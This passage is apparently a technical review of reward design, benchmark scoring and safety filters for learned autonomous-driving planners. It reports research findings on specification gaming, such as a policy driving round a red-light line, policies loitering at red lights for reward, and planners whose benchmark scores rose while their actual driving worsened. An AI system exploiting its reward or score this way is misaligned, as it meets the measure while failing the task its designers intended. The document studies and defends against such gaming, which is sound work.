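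With this design, the policy no longer has to crash in order to learn not to. But the limits rely on predicted paths, so a wrong prediction can still lead to a collision. The only test was a simulated merge in which cars from both sides had to swap over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues called it a demonstration, used proprietary software and gave no crash rates. (Other researchers keep safety within training, as a constraint on the policy.)

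### Gigaflow: a trillion steps of practice

Simulators have since become fast enough to test the argument. Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in 2025, trains by self-play, without recordings of human driving. One policy controls all the cars, pedestrians and cyclists in a simulated town and learns from what happens to each of them, so the surrounding traffic improves as the policy does. In a long self-play test, Gigaflow drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres for each collision or departure from the road, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026).

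Gigaflow draws reward weights at random for each road user and includes them in the policy's input, so some drivers avoid collisions above all else while others largely ignore collisions. The policy learns to drive among all of these drivers, and researchers choose the weights they want after training.

Sisask and colleagues, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, built a similar system. Its rewards and penalties follow Gigaflow's:

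- The car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint, roughly every five seconds.
- It loses up to $1+0.1v$ points for hitting another vehicle or the road's edge at $v$ metres per second.
- It loses up to 1 point for crossing a red light's stop line.
- Small terms cover hard braking and cornering, position in the lane, direction, and moving at 2.5 metres per second or more.

At 10 metres per second, the largest collision penalty is 2 points, equal to the reward for eight waypoints. That is far below $1/p$ for a car that crashes once in millions of kilometres. The 2016 argument requires such a large penalty because it assumes that recklessness brings a steady gain. If a careful car reaches its waypoints almost as quickly as a reckless one, a small penalty is enough. When the collision weight is 0.5 or more, a crash also ends the drive, so the car loses the reward for every later waypoint too.

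The sample-size part of the argument still applies, but simulators can now supply much of the data needed. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) puts Gigaflow's training at a trillion samples. If each sample covers a tenth of a second at 10 metres per second, that is a billion kilometres. Even at the final policy's incident rate, that distance would include about 330 incidents to learn from. But it would include only about 28 fatal accidents at the human rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues later used, one per million hours, and probably none for a car a thousand times safer.

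All this holds only for simulated traffic. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained purely to maximise reward can drift away from human behaviour and then fail to coordinate with people, so it adds a reward for behaving as a model of human drivers would. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that Gigaflow trained only on synthetic maps and used the same physics for all road users. *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own physics and rewards. Some evidence suggests that self-play is also useful outside the simulator. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), performance improved in proportion to the amount of self-play, and the skills transferred to real sensor data after researchers adapted the perception system.

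### What the Tartu policies learned to get around

Sisask and colleagues trained two small policies on a map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes, then tested them on three sets of routes in CARLA. CARLA's driving score, which has a maximum of 100, multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that falls with each infraction. Gigaflow scored between 92 and 99, and the Tartu policies scored between 17 and 30. The reward is only one possible reason for the gap, since the Tartu policies were about a tenth of Gigaflow's size and had never trained on CARLA's maps.

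The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations by one of the policies. About 16% were specification gaming. In the training simulator, a red light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and the car loses points for touching it. The policy had learned to swerve into the oncoming lane, drive round the end of the line and continue through the red light. The other 84% occurred because the training simulator and CARLA define a violation differently. The car had crossed the line before the light turned red, which was allowed in training, but CARLA also counts a violation if the car is not yet fully in the junction when the light changes.

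The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop lines from give-way lines, so the researchers set no penalty for driving over either. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, the car had nobody to give way to. In 24% it gave way but stopped in the wrong place, and in the remaining 14% it failed to stop and created a danger. The policy had mostly learned to give way, because failing to do so causes collisions, but it wasn't penalised for driving through an empty junction without stopping.

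Gigaflow committed very few red-light violations, although Sisask and colleagues believe it used almost the same reward for traffic lights. They don't know why the results differ. They also found that Gigaflow's paper contains conflicting claims about the reward at stop lines, so incomplete descriptions are still a problem years after Knox and colleagues' survey.

### CaRL: one simple reward against many hints

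Jaeger and colleagues tested whether shaping is necessary. They compared their reward with that of Roach, a popular planner trained in CARLA. Roach's reward uses hand-written rules to set a target speed, position and direction for the car, and gives points for being close to these targets. This gives the policy feedback at every step, but it also treats the targets as the best possible ones.

It also let a car collect points continuously by waiting at a red light, where the right speed is zero. Lights in CARLA usually stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some policies learned to sit through the green light and collect more points during the next red one. Most stopped doing this later in training, but even the final policy slowed down as it approached green lights, presumably to catch the next red.

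CaRL's reward at each time step is

$$r_t=RC_t\prod_i m_{i,t}-T_t$$

Here $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in step $t$. Each multiplier $m_{i,t}$ is 1 unless the car breaks a lesser rule, such as the speed limit, which lowers it. A major infraction, such as a collision, ends the drive. $T_t$ is an additional penalty of 1 if the drive ends because the car collides or runs a red light, and zero otherwise. The whole route is worth 100 points, and the car can earn the points for each part only once, so it earns nothing by waiting.

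Older work had found that simple rewards give too little feedback in traffic. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this for small mini-batches, which are the sets of samples that training averages over for each update. With larger ones, the result reversed:

| Reward | Driving score, mini-batch of 256 | Driving score, mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

These are averages over five training runs. With the larger mini-batch, the policy trained on Roach's reward learned not to drive on many routes, because a stationary car still earns reward for its position and direction. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that averaging over more samples removes the random variation that would otherwise help the policy escape this local optimum.

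They then increased the training data from 10 million samples to 300 million, with mini-batches of 16,384, and the score rose from 31 to 64. On the same routes, Roach scored 22 with its original settings, and a policy that imitates a rule-based planner scored 62. The rule-based planner itself scored 73, but it was given in advance the kind of hazard in each test. On nuPlan, a benchmark based on real traffic, CaRL scored 90.6 out of 100 when other cars could react, while the best rule-based planner scored 92.1. A version of CaRL trained on a billion samples scored 93.1. Gigaflow scored 93.8 with a thousand times as many samples, but the total computing was similar because its simulator is much faster.

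This is good evidence that elaborate shaping can limit a policy's performance. It is weaker evidence about safety, because Jaeger and colleagues designed the reward to match the driving score they then used for testing. The reward would also fail Knox and colleagues' second check, since a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points and a parked car earns none. Jaeger and colleagues kept the final penalty small so that an untrained policy would not lose points by starting to drive. A car that crashes still loses the points for the rest of the route, but this reward gives a policy no reason to refuse a trip, even in thick fog.

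### Adding rewards one at a time

Recent systems often start with imitation and add rewards afterwards. Yasarla, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE*, did this at Qualcomm with an end-to-end planner and measured the effect of adding each group of rewards on the simulated test Bench2Drive:

| Training | Driving score | Routes completed without failure |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 79.6 | 59.1% |
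| Plus a shared reward for avoiding collisions | 81.1 | 62.2% |
| Plus rewards for each vehicle's progress and time to collision | 83.4 | 66.9% |
| Plus a reward for varied behaviour | 85.2 | 67.5% |

The steps are small compared with what imitation had already achieved, and each result depends on the order in which the researchers added the rewards. The last reward encourages simulated drivers to behave differently from each other, which makes the traffic more varied but isn't itself a goal of driving. The policy could also be too careful. In one unprotected left turn, it avoided a possible collision by steering out of its lane for about a metre.

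Yasarla and colleagues call the time-to-collision term in their reward function a penalty, but the published formula adds a number that grows as a collision gets closer. Taken literally, it would reward near misses. The sign is probably a misprint, but anyone who copied the formula would train a dangerous policy.

### What keeps a car moving if only collisions count?

If a reward only penalises collisions, the obvious solution is to stay parked. The reward in *Imitation Is Not Enough* covered only distance to other vehicles and to the road's edge, but the policies still drove. Jaeger and colleagues give two reasons. The main method also trained the policy to imitate human drivers, which encouraged it to move, and the replayed traffic could not react, so it would run into a car that stood still. If the traffic could react, standing still would be optimal under the reward alone.

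*DriveAnchor* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner from the Chinese delivery company Meituan with an even narrower reward. The reward is the number of points along an eight-second trajectory that the car passes before it hits a fixed obstacle or the road's edge. A trajectory that hits nothing gets the maximum reward, so a stationary car would normally get the maximum too.

The planner kept moving because training never stopped pulling it towards recorded driving. The quantity that training minimises is

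$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{recorded}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}$$

The first term mainly measures how far the planner's corrections are from those that would reproduce the recorded trajectory, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the collision reward. In 10,000 test scenes, the share of candidate trajectories that hit something fixed within eight seconds fell from 56.5% to 7.2%. The average distance between the human's trajectory and the closest candidate also fell, from 2.27 metres to 1.34. On nuPlan, whose score includes progress and moving traffic, the gain was much smaller, from 74.3 to 74.7.

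Meituan has deployed the system on thousands of vehicles. In these vehicles, the learned planner only proposes trajectories, and a rule-based selector rejects any that fail its checks. These include checks for moving traffic, which the reward does not take into account. The selector then ranks the remaining trajectories by safety, efficiency and comfort, and this ranking provides another incentive for the car to move.

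## Do planners exploit the scores that train and test them?

Researchers often train and test a planner on the same score. CaRL matched its reward to the driving score used in its test, and SparseDriveV2 learned to predict the components of the NAVSIM score. Such a planner can raise its score by driving better, but it can also get worse at anything the score leaves out.

### How NAVSIM scores a trajectory

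An open-loop test compares a plan with a recording of a human driver. This is easy to run, but it penalizes safe plans that differ from what the human did. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated or real car and is scored on what happens. In simulation, this requires new camera images whenever the car leaves the recorded path.

*NAVSIM* (2024) describes a compromise. The planner receives real sensor data once and commits to a four-second trajectory. A simulated controller steers the car along it while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The benchmark then calculates

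$$\text{Score}=NC\cdot DAC\cdot\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,C}{12}$$

- $NC$ covers collisions. It is 0 if the car is at fault in hitting a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- $DAC$ is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise.
- $EP$ is progress along the route, as a share of what a rule-based reference planner could safely achieve. It can't exceed 1.
- $TTC$ is 0 if the car, by holding its speed and direction, would at any moment be too close in time to a collision.
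- $C$ is comfort, which is 0 if acceleration or jerk passes a threshold.

The first two terms multiply everything else, so a planner cannot make up for hitting a cyclist by making more progress. The other three form a weighted sum, so a planner can offset a loss on one with a gain on another.

Suppose a car approaches a red light at an empty junction, where the reference planner would drive 20 metres and stop. In trajectory A, the car stops after 18 metres but brakes too hard to pass the comfort test. In trajectory B, it drives smoothly through the red light and covers 40 metres.

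| Trajectory | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stops, but brakes hard | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.79 |
| B: runs the red light | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The harsh braking lowers A's score from 0.96 to 0.79, while B gets full marks because the formula has no term for traffic lights. It has no term for stop signs either, and it doesn't penalise the car for being hit from behind. If A had also hit a traffic cone, its score would have fallen by at least half, and hitting a pedestrian would have reduced it to zero.

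*Latent-WAM* (2026) gives in full a second version of the score, which multiplies by two more terms, for traffic lights and driving direction, so B would normally score zero. *FPD-Drive* (2026) gives the thresholds for direction: up to 2 metres of wrong-way travel leaves the score unchanged, 2 to 6 metres halves it, and anything longer reduces it to zero. *PlanWAM* (2026) describes an exception in which the planner gets full marks for any term on which the recorded human scored zero. So if the human ran the red light, B can run it without a penalty.

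### How open-loop accuracy misled researchers

NAVSIM's formula is based on that of an older benchmark, nuPlan, which divides 1,300 hours of recorded driving into 15-second scenarios. nuPlan has one score for matching the human's path over eight seconds and others for driving in closed loop. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that planners that did well at matching the human's path tended to do badly in closed loop, and vice versa.

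| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Both | 84 | 92 |

The Intelligent Driver Model dates from 2000. It follows the middle of the lane and sets its acceleration with one formula:

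$$\frac{dv}{dt}=a\left(1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{k}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $s^*$ the safety margin. Engineers choose the acceleration limit $a$ and the exponent $k$ by hand. On an empty road, the last term is zero and the car speeds up until it reaches $v_0$. As the gap shrinks towards $s^*$, the last term grows and the car stops accelerating or brakes. This formula outperformed every learned planner in the closed-loop comparison.

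PDM-Open had the best open-loop score, although it received no information about other road users, only its own recent motion and the centre line of its route. In closed loop, small errors in each plan affected the next, as with other imitation policies, and in one example it ended up off the road.

PDM-Closed improves on the old formula by trying 15 versions of it, which combine five target speeds with three positions across the lane. It simulates each version for four seconds and picks the one with the highest score. This score closely resembles nuPlan's own, so some of PDM-Closed's lead may come from optimising directly for the test. The planner also had perfect information about nearby objects and never changed lanes.

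Dauner and colleagues then doubled their planner's open-loop score without changing how it drove. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan, so they let a small network adjust the later points to look more like human driving. An early version of this hybrid planner won nuPlan's 2023 challenge, which averaged open-loop and closed-loop scores. The designers, rather than the policy, exploited the score, and they did so openly. They concluded that nobody should use open-loop accuracy as a main measure of planning.

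### How do learned planners compare now?

On nuPlan, learned planners have caught up with rule-based ones, and the version of CaRL with the most training slightly outscored the best rule-based planner. Learned planners still do worse in tests that concentrate on dangerous events. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a comparison covering 28 kinds of event, in which the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases and a rule-based planner in 81%. Better open-loop scores did not reliably lead to better closed-loop results. One learned planner, ReCogDrive, scores about 0.87 on NAVSIM after imitation training. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) reports that the same kind of model succeeded in only 29% of scenarios on NavSafe-∞, a closed-loop benchmark of 280 safety-relevant scenarios.

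Rule-based planners have an advantage in many of these tests because the simulator gives them the exact position of everything around them. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in 16-second simulated drives. PDM-Closed succeeded in 89.7% of events when it was given the true positions of other vehicles, but in only 71.4% when it used the output of a publicly released camera-based detector that had been transferred to a new car. The same change reduced the success rate of Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, from 56.8% to 48.0%. Better perception would therefore help both planners, but perception doesn't account for the gap between them.

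The same researchers at Toyota and the University of North Texas scored 13 public end-to-end planners on recorded city driving. The most frequent failure was planning to drive into the stationary vehicle ahead as a queue began to move. Nine of the 13 did this in at least half of the frames in which the car was waiting in a queue.

### Scores that rise while the driving gets worse

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, also looked for faults that NAVSIM's score misses. They built 42 pairs of trajectories that were almost identical in everything the original formula measures. One trajectory in each pair went against traffic, for 8.8 metres on average. The average difference in score was 0.00002.

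A blind spot matters more if training makes planners use it. They therefore compared public models before and after reinforcement learning:

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Compliance with driving direction |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller version | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 |
| ReCogDrive, larger version | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 |

Both versions of ReCogDrive scored higher, but their compliance with the direction of traffic fell by about one percentage point or less. NoRD improved on both measures. Unmeasured behaviour can therefore get worse when a planner is trained on an incomplete score, but it doesn't always.

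The simulated controller hides other changes in the plans. After reinforcement learning, the smaller ReCogDrive planned peak accelerations of 2.84 metres per second squared, up from 1.14. But the controller smoothed the plans, so the car's actual peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. The score depends on the smoothed motion, so the rougher plans barely lowered it. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) points to a similar problem in open-loop training, where a plan can score well even if it would be hard for a controller to follow.

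To see which faults in the plans the controller was masking, the researchers ran five planners in closed loop twice, once with the controller and once with the car following each plan exactly. For three of the five, reinforcement learning improved the score with the controller and lowered it without. In the most extreme case, Qwen-Drive's score rose from 0.70 to 0.83 with the controller and fell from 0.79 to 0.40 without it. Without the controller, it left the road in 111 of 288 scenes, up from 26 before reinforcement learning. It kept planning to slow down, but each new plan replaced the slowdown with a higher speed.

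The test without a controller is less realistic, because no real car follows a plan exactly. But a real car's controller also differs from NAVSIM's, and a planner whose improvement depends on one controller may lose that improvement with another.

### Two ways to game a human rating

Scores based on human judgement have gaps too. Waymo's dataset for end-to-end driving includes scenes in which people rated up to three possible trajectories. A planner's trajectory gets a high score if it stays close to one that the raters liked. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, identify two ways a policy could exploit this score during training:

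- The score checks the car's position only at 3 and 5 seconds. A trajectory can wander in between and lose nothing.
- The score uses whichever rated trajectory gives the best result. A policy can learn to match the easiest highly rated shape in the training scenes, without learning what people prefer in general.

The team, at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and two universities, changed the training reward to block both. It checks the position every second from 1 to 5 seconds, and replaces the best match with a weighted average over all the rated trajectories. If trajectory $p$ has rating $y_p$, and $d_p$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the car gets further from it, the reward at each check is

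$$\tilde R=\sum_p \frac{e^{\tau y_p}}{\sum_q e^{\tau y_q}}\;y_p\,d_p$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the highest-rated trajectory dominates. Suppose the raters gave one trajectory 10 and another 6, and the policy matches the second exactly while staying far from the first. The original score would give the policy 6. With $\tau=0.3$, the setting in the main experiment, the second trajectory has a weight of 0.23 and the policy gets about 1.4. The policy can't change these weights, because they depend only on the ratings.

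The researchers used 338 driving sequences for training and another 100 for testing. The original reward reached a best test score of 7.99. Replacing the best match with a weighted average raised this to 8.15, while adding the extra position checks alone gave 7.97, slightly less than the original. The main version, with both changes, reached 8.21. The test used the standard score, which still covers only the positions at 3 and 5 seconds, so it couldn't measure any improvement in between. The researchers also used test scores to choose the best point in each training run, which makes all these figures somewhat optimistic.

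Lu, Huang and colleagues don't show a policy wandering between the checkpoints, so this was a precaution. Their closest evidence of gaming comes from a version trained on only one type of manoeuvre per scene. Its score on the training scenes kept rising, to 8.16, while its test score fell from a peak of 7.86. They call this "the standard signature of reward hacking", but ordinary overfitting to 338 sequences would look the same. It also happened with the modified reward. The main version, trained on eight types of manoeuvre in every scene, avoided this decline.

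### The best open-loop score and the worst closed-loop success

*Beyond the Benchmark* reports the sharpest conflict between a score and the driving it should measure. The paper adapts a public planner, SimWAM, to a new car using 13 km of recorded city driving. It first trains the planner to imitate the human driver, then tries several kinds of reinforcement learning. The first kind uses a trajectory reward, which scores each complete plan with an extended NAVSIM formula that includes stop signs, pedestrian crossings and people directing traffic.

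They tested the results in 90 four-second events, half of them chosen because the original planner had failed them in open loop. A generative model produced the camera images as the car moved, and the planner made a new plan about every half second.

| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | Collisions | Stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 10.0% |
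| Imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, then trajectory reward | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, then practice in generated video | 0.779 | 93.0% | 1.5% | 3.7% |
| Imitation, then human-anchored reward | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

The explanation is in the first half second of each plan, the only part the car carries out before it plans again. After imitation, the planner began its plans 0.64 metres per second faster than the car was travelling, compared with 0.18 for the original planner. Training with the trajectory reward did not remove this bias, which was then 0.70. If the bias stayed constant, seven plans in a row would add nearly 5 metres per second, or about 18 km/h, to the car's speed.

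The reward covered the whole plan and was barely affected by the fast start. When the researchers made the first segment of a human trajectory 1 metre per second faster and left the rest unchanged, the score changed by less than 0.001 on average. Most of the gain in open-loop score came from comfort.

This explains well why the collisions that imitation introduced persisted. It explains less convincingly why collisions rose further, from 7.8% to 12.2%, since the bias hardly changed.

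The human-anchored reward scores what happens when the car repeatedly carries out only the first part of each plan. During training, the planner sees the recorded camera images, but its speed and other motion inputs come from its own driving. The reward for a plan is

$$R=R_{\text{executed}}\,(0.5+0.5\,R_{\text{human}})$$

where $R_{\text{executed}}$ is the driving score of the resulting motion. $R_{\text{human}}$ is 1 if the car's initial change of speed is close to the range of human drivers in similar conditions, and falls to 0 outside it or if the first segment is unsafe. A plan that would otherwise score 0.9 therefore gets 0.45 if it starts with an unusually large burst of speed. This training reduced the bias to −0.07 metres per second.

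Most of the benefit came from scoring the executed motion, which alone gave a success rate of 94.4%. Imitation was also necessary. Without it, the success rate reached only 84.8% under the human-anchored reward and fell to 62.6% under the trajectory reward, with collisions in a quarter of events.

The reversal did not recur when the researchers repeated the experiment on NAVSIM data. The trajectory reward raised closed-loop success from 88.3% to 89.6%, while the human-anchored reward reached 90.9%. The danger seems to depend on the data and on how biased the planner already is. The drop from 84.4% to 78.1% in the first experiment amounts to only about six of 90 events per run, though it is an average over three training runs.

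### Changing the reward during training

Training a planner directly on the NAVSIM score can also lower that score. In *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) started with a planner that had learned by imitation and scored 87.8 out of 100, then trained it with the score as the reward. Progress rose from 81.7 to 88.8, but the safety terms fell, and after three passes through the training data the overall score was down to 85.7. Ye and colleagues explain that progress is the easiest part of the formula to improve, so the planner learned to drive aggressively first.

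This is called the Run phase. The Walk phase that follows gives no reward to an unsafe plan. A safe plan earns points for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and finishing near where the human did. This reward doesn't include progress directly, but a penalty for moving too far from the Run policy helps preserve what that policy learned.

| Order of training | Collision term | Drivable-area term | Time-to-collision term | Progress | NAVSIM score |
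|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run only | 94.8 | 95.1 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 85.7 |
| Walk only | 99.1 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 81.5 | 89.7 |
| Both at once | 98.0 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Walk, then Run | 98.9 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
| Run, then Walk | 98.6 | 97.3 | 95.5 | 88.9 | 91.8 |

Run-then-Walk has the highest score and needs half as many passes as the older Walk-then-Run recipe. But it is slightly worse on all three safety terms, and its higher score comes from making more progress. Adding time to collision to the Walk reward improved all three safety terms a little, but progress fell and the score dropped to 91.2, so the researchers left it out. The score therefore influenced both the policy and the researchers' choice of training method.

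The Run phase is a poor example of gaming, because the policy's score fell. But it shows that a policy may optimize the easiest term of a reward at the expense of the others, even when safety is a multiplier in the formula.

### Has a planner gamed its score on the road?

The clearest examples of a policy exploiting its reward still come from simulators. The Tartu policy drove round the end of a red-light line, and other policies collected points by waiting at red lights. In both cases, researchers could see the exploit and trace it to a specific part of the reward. The evidence from ReCogDrive and SimWAM is weaker. Some of their driving got worse as training raised their scores, but researchers have not identified a specific exploit in either planner.

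None of these studies shows a planner exploiting its score in a car on the road. *Beyond the Benchmark* installed part of its corrected perception system in a real vehicle's software, but tested the planner only on recordings and in simulation. Outsiders would also find such exploitation hard to recognise. Waymo, for example, keeps its planner's code private, so someone who saw one of its cars drive badly could not check whether a flaw in the reward was the cause.

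## How are rules and learned planners joined in one vehicle?

Training can raise a network's score and still make its driving worse, so several companies check a learned planner's output before the car acts on it. Engineers can combine written rules with a learned planner in four ways: they can use the rules to select from the network's proposals, override its plan, limit violations during training, or grade the examples it learns from. The first two methods operate on the road in every planning cycle, but the other two affect only training, so nothing checks the finished planner's output unless its builders also add a filter.

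### Choosing from a network's proposals

A planner of this kind repeats the following steps several times a second:

1. The network proposes a set of trajectories.
2. Prediction software estimates where other road users will be.
3. Written checks reject any trajectory that would hit something, leave the road or break another hard limit.
4. A formula ranks the remaining trajectories by safety, progress and comfort, and the car follows the best one.
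5. If the checks reject every trajectory, the car carries out a prepared manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop.

Meituan's delivery vehicles use a selector like this. PDM-Closed, which chooses among simple driving formulas in the same way, scored 15 points higher on nuPlan than the basic formula, but it had perfect information about nearby objects. *Hydra-MDP++* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) warns that rule-based planners become extremely unpredictable when such information is inaccurate.

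A selector also depends on at least one proposal being good. In Meituan's tests, 7.2% of candidate trajectories hit a fixed object. If candidates failed independently, the chance of all ten in a set failing would be less than one in 100 billion. But the same network generates all ten from the same view of the road, so if it misses a barrier, they may all run into it.

### Overriding the plan with a safety filter

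*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) distinguishes three ways to safeguard a learned policy's actions. Masking restricts the policy to actions that have passed a check. Replacement, which includes shields, swaps an unsafe action for one known to be safe. Projection changes the action just enough to make it safe, often using a control barrier function, which measures how much safety margin is left.

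Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle $x$ metres ahead, and can brake at $b=6$ m/s². It needs $v^2/2b=12$ metres to stop, so its spare distance is

$$h=x-\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

If $h$ is negative, the car can't stop in time. A shield works out what $h$ would be after the proposed action and orders full braking if the result is negative. A barrier filter also limits how quickly the spare distance may shrink. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the condition as

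$$h_{t+1}\ge(1-\eta)\,h_t$$

With $\eta=0.2$, the car may use up at most a fifth of its spare distance in one step. The filter finds the acceleration closest to the policy's choice that meets this condition. Below, each step lasts 0.1 seconds, and the policy wants to hold its speed of 12 metres per second:

| Distance to obstacle | Spare distance | Shield | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 8 m | No change | No change |
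| 17.5 m | 5.5 m | No change | Brakes at 0.5 m/s² |
| 15 m | 3 m | No change | Brakes at 3.0 m/s² |
| 13 m | 1 m | Brakes at 6 m/s² | Brakes at 5.0 m/s² |

The barrier filter starts braking gently when the obstacle is 18 metres away. The shield does nothing until the distance is about 13 metres, then brakes as hard as it can.

The filter works only if $h$ accounts for the car's speed as well as its distance from the obstacle. If $h$ were the distance alone, the same condition would first restrict the car at 6 metres, when it needs 12 metres to stop, and no available braking could prevent the crash. Xu and colleagues say that many barrier filters have a version of this fault because they check only one step ahead.

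Their own filter predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked to a stop along its route, and uses the smallest predicted clearance as the margin. If a quick calculation can't find a small correction that passes an exact check, the vehicle brakes. They prove that braking remains a safe option at every step, provided the vehicles start in a safe state.

Xu and colleagues tested the filter in simulations of a roundabout with 16 vehicles and a junction with 12, both in Aachen, Germany. It prevented every collision, even though they deliberately chose poorly trained policies. They also compared filtered policies with 1,264 human-driven vehicles recorded at the roundabout. Over 115 km, the median journey took 14% less time than the human drivers', and there were no collisions. But the proof assumes that all vehicles cooperate, share their positions and routes without delay, and move exactly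 as the model predicts. On a public road, a car has to make assumptions about drivers who don't share this information, as it does under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

### What a policy learns behind a filter

A filter can also keep training from correcting the policy's mistakes. In the last row of the table, the car brakes at 5 m/s² whether the policy proposes holding its speed or accelerating hard. Both choices earn the same reward, so the reward does not teach the policy to brake.

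*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) measured how much learned policies can rely on a safety filter in a simulation with three agents and four obstacles. When the researchers removed the filter, a policy trained with one common algorithm collided in 98.3% of episodes, while a policy trained with another algorithm collided in 8.0%, so reliance depends heavily on the training method. The researchers then trained policies to imitate a filtered controller as well. Without the filter, these policies did not collide in the original setting, but they collided in 2% to 13% of episodes with 16 agents.

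Gentler methods can also reduce reliance on the filter. Xu and colleagues penalise the policy in proportion to how much the filter changes the vehicle's next speed and steering angle. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) found that policies relied too heavily on a shield that was switched off suddenly, and proposed applying it less and less often during training so that the policy starts to experience the results of its own bad choices.

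If the safety filter stays on, a learned policy's reliance on it may not matter. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) takes this view, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports it by proving that a policy trained behind a filter eventually performs as well as one trained with the safety limits in mind, provided the filter blocks every unsafe action and no more than necessary. Training with the filter can also help the policy work with it. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), policies learn to avoid needless overrides because they experience the interruptions in training.

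The proof assumes an ideal filter, but real filters miss hazards and raise false alarms. A policy that has learned to rely on its filter for braking offers little protection when the filter misses an obstacle. Two layers are much safer than one only if they tend to fail at different times.

### When the override is the hazard

Hard braking, which many filters treat as the safe option, may endanger whoever is behind. Suppose another car is following 10 metres behind the car in the braking example, also at 12 metres per second. If its driver takes one second to react and then brakes just as hard, it hits the first car at about 18 km/h. If the obstacle was a false detection, the filter caused a crash when the road ahead was clear.

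In March 2025, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled the driving software in 258 vehicles because it could brake hard unexpectedly. According to NHTSA, this could happen when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crossing. Claims Journal (2025) reported that two rear-end collisions had injured motorcyclists. Zoox told NHTSA that the software may have "incorrectly anticipated a collision". This description refers to the driving software as a whole, so either the main planner or a separate check could have ordered the braking.

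A safety filter that steers a car away from one hazard can push it towards another that the filter doesn't measure. In *ShieldNN* (2020), training with a filter designed to keep simulated cars clear of obstacles led them to hit the kerb more often.

False alarms are common even in simple tests. The filter in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) removed all collisions in 100 simulated junction scenes, but it also intervened when no collision would have happened. Developers can reduce false alarms by delaying braking, as Uber did in the test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, but this also delays the response to a real emergency.

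*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) makes the filter stricter when the policy is less confident, instead of using a single fixed setting. In early tests on small race cars, it matched the lap times of the most permissive filter in familiar conditions and the safety of the strictest filter in unfamiliar ones. This depends on the policy becoming less confident in unfamiliar conditions, but networks can be highly confident and still wrong. Collision counts alone would not show the drawbacks of a strict filter, so *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), which filters a policy for following the car ahead, also records the size of the corrections, the jerk and the share of steps that use emergency braking.

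### Setting a limit on violations in training

With a fixed penalty, designers have to guess in advance how large it should be. Constrained reinforcement learning lets them set a limit on violations instead. If $J_R(\pi)$ is a policy's expected reward and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total of violations, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

The usual method adds a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier:

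$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha(J_C(\pi)-d)\big)$$

The multiplier rises while violations exceed the limit and falls once they are below it. The step size $\alpha$ sets how quickly it changes.

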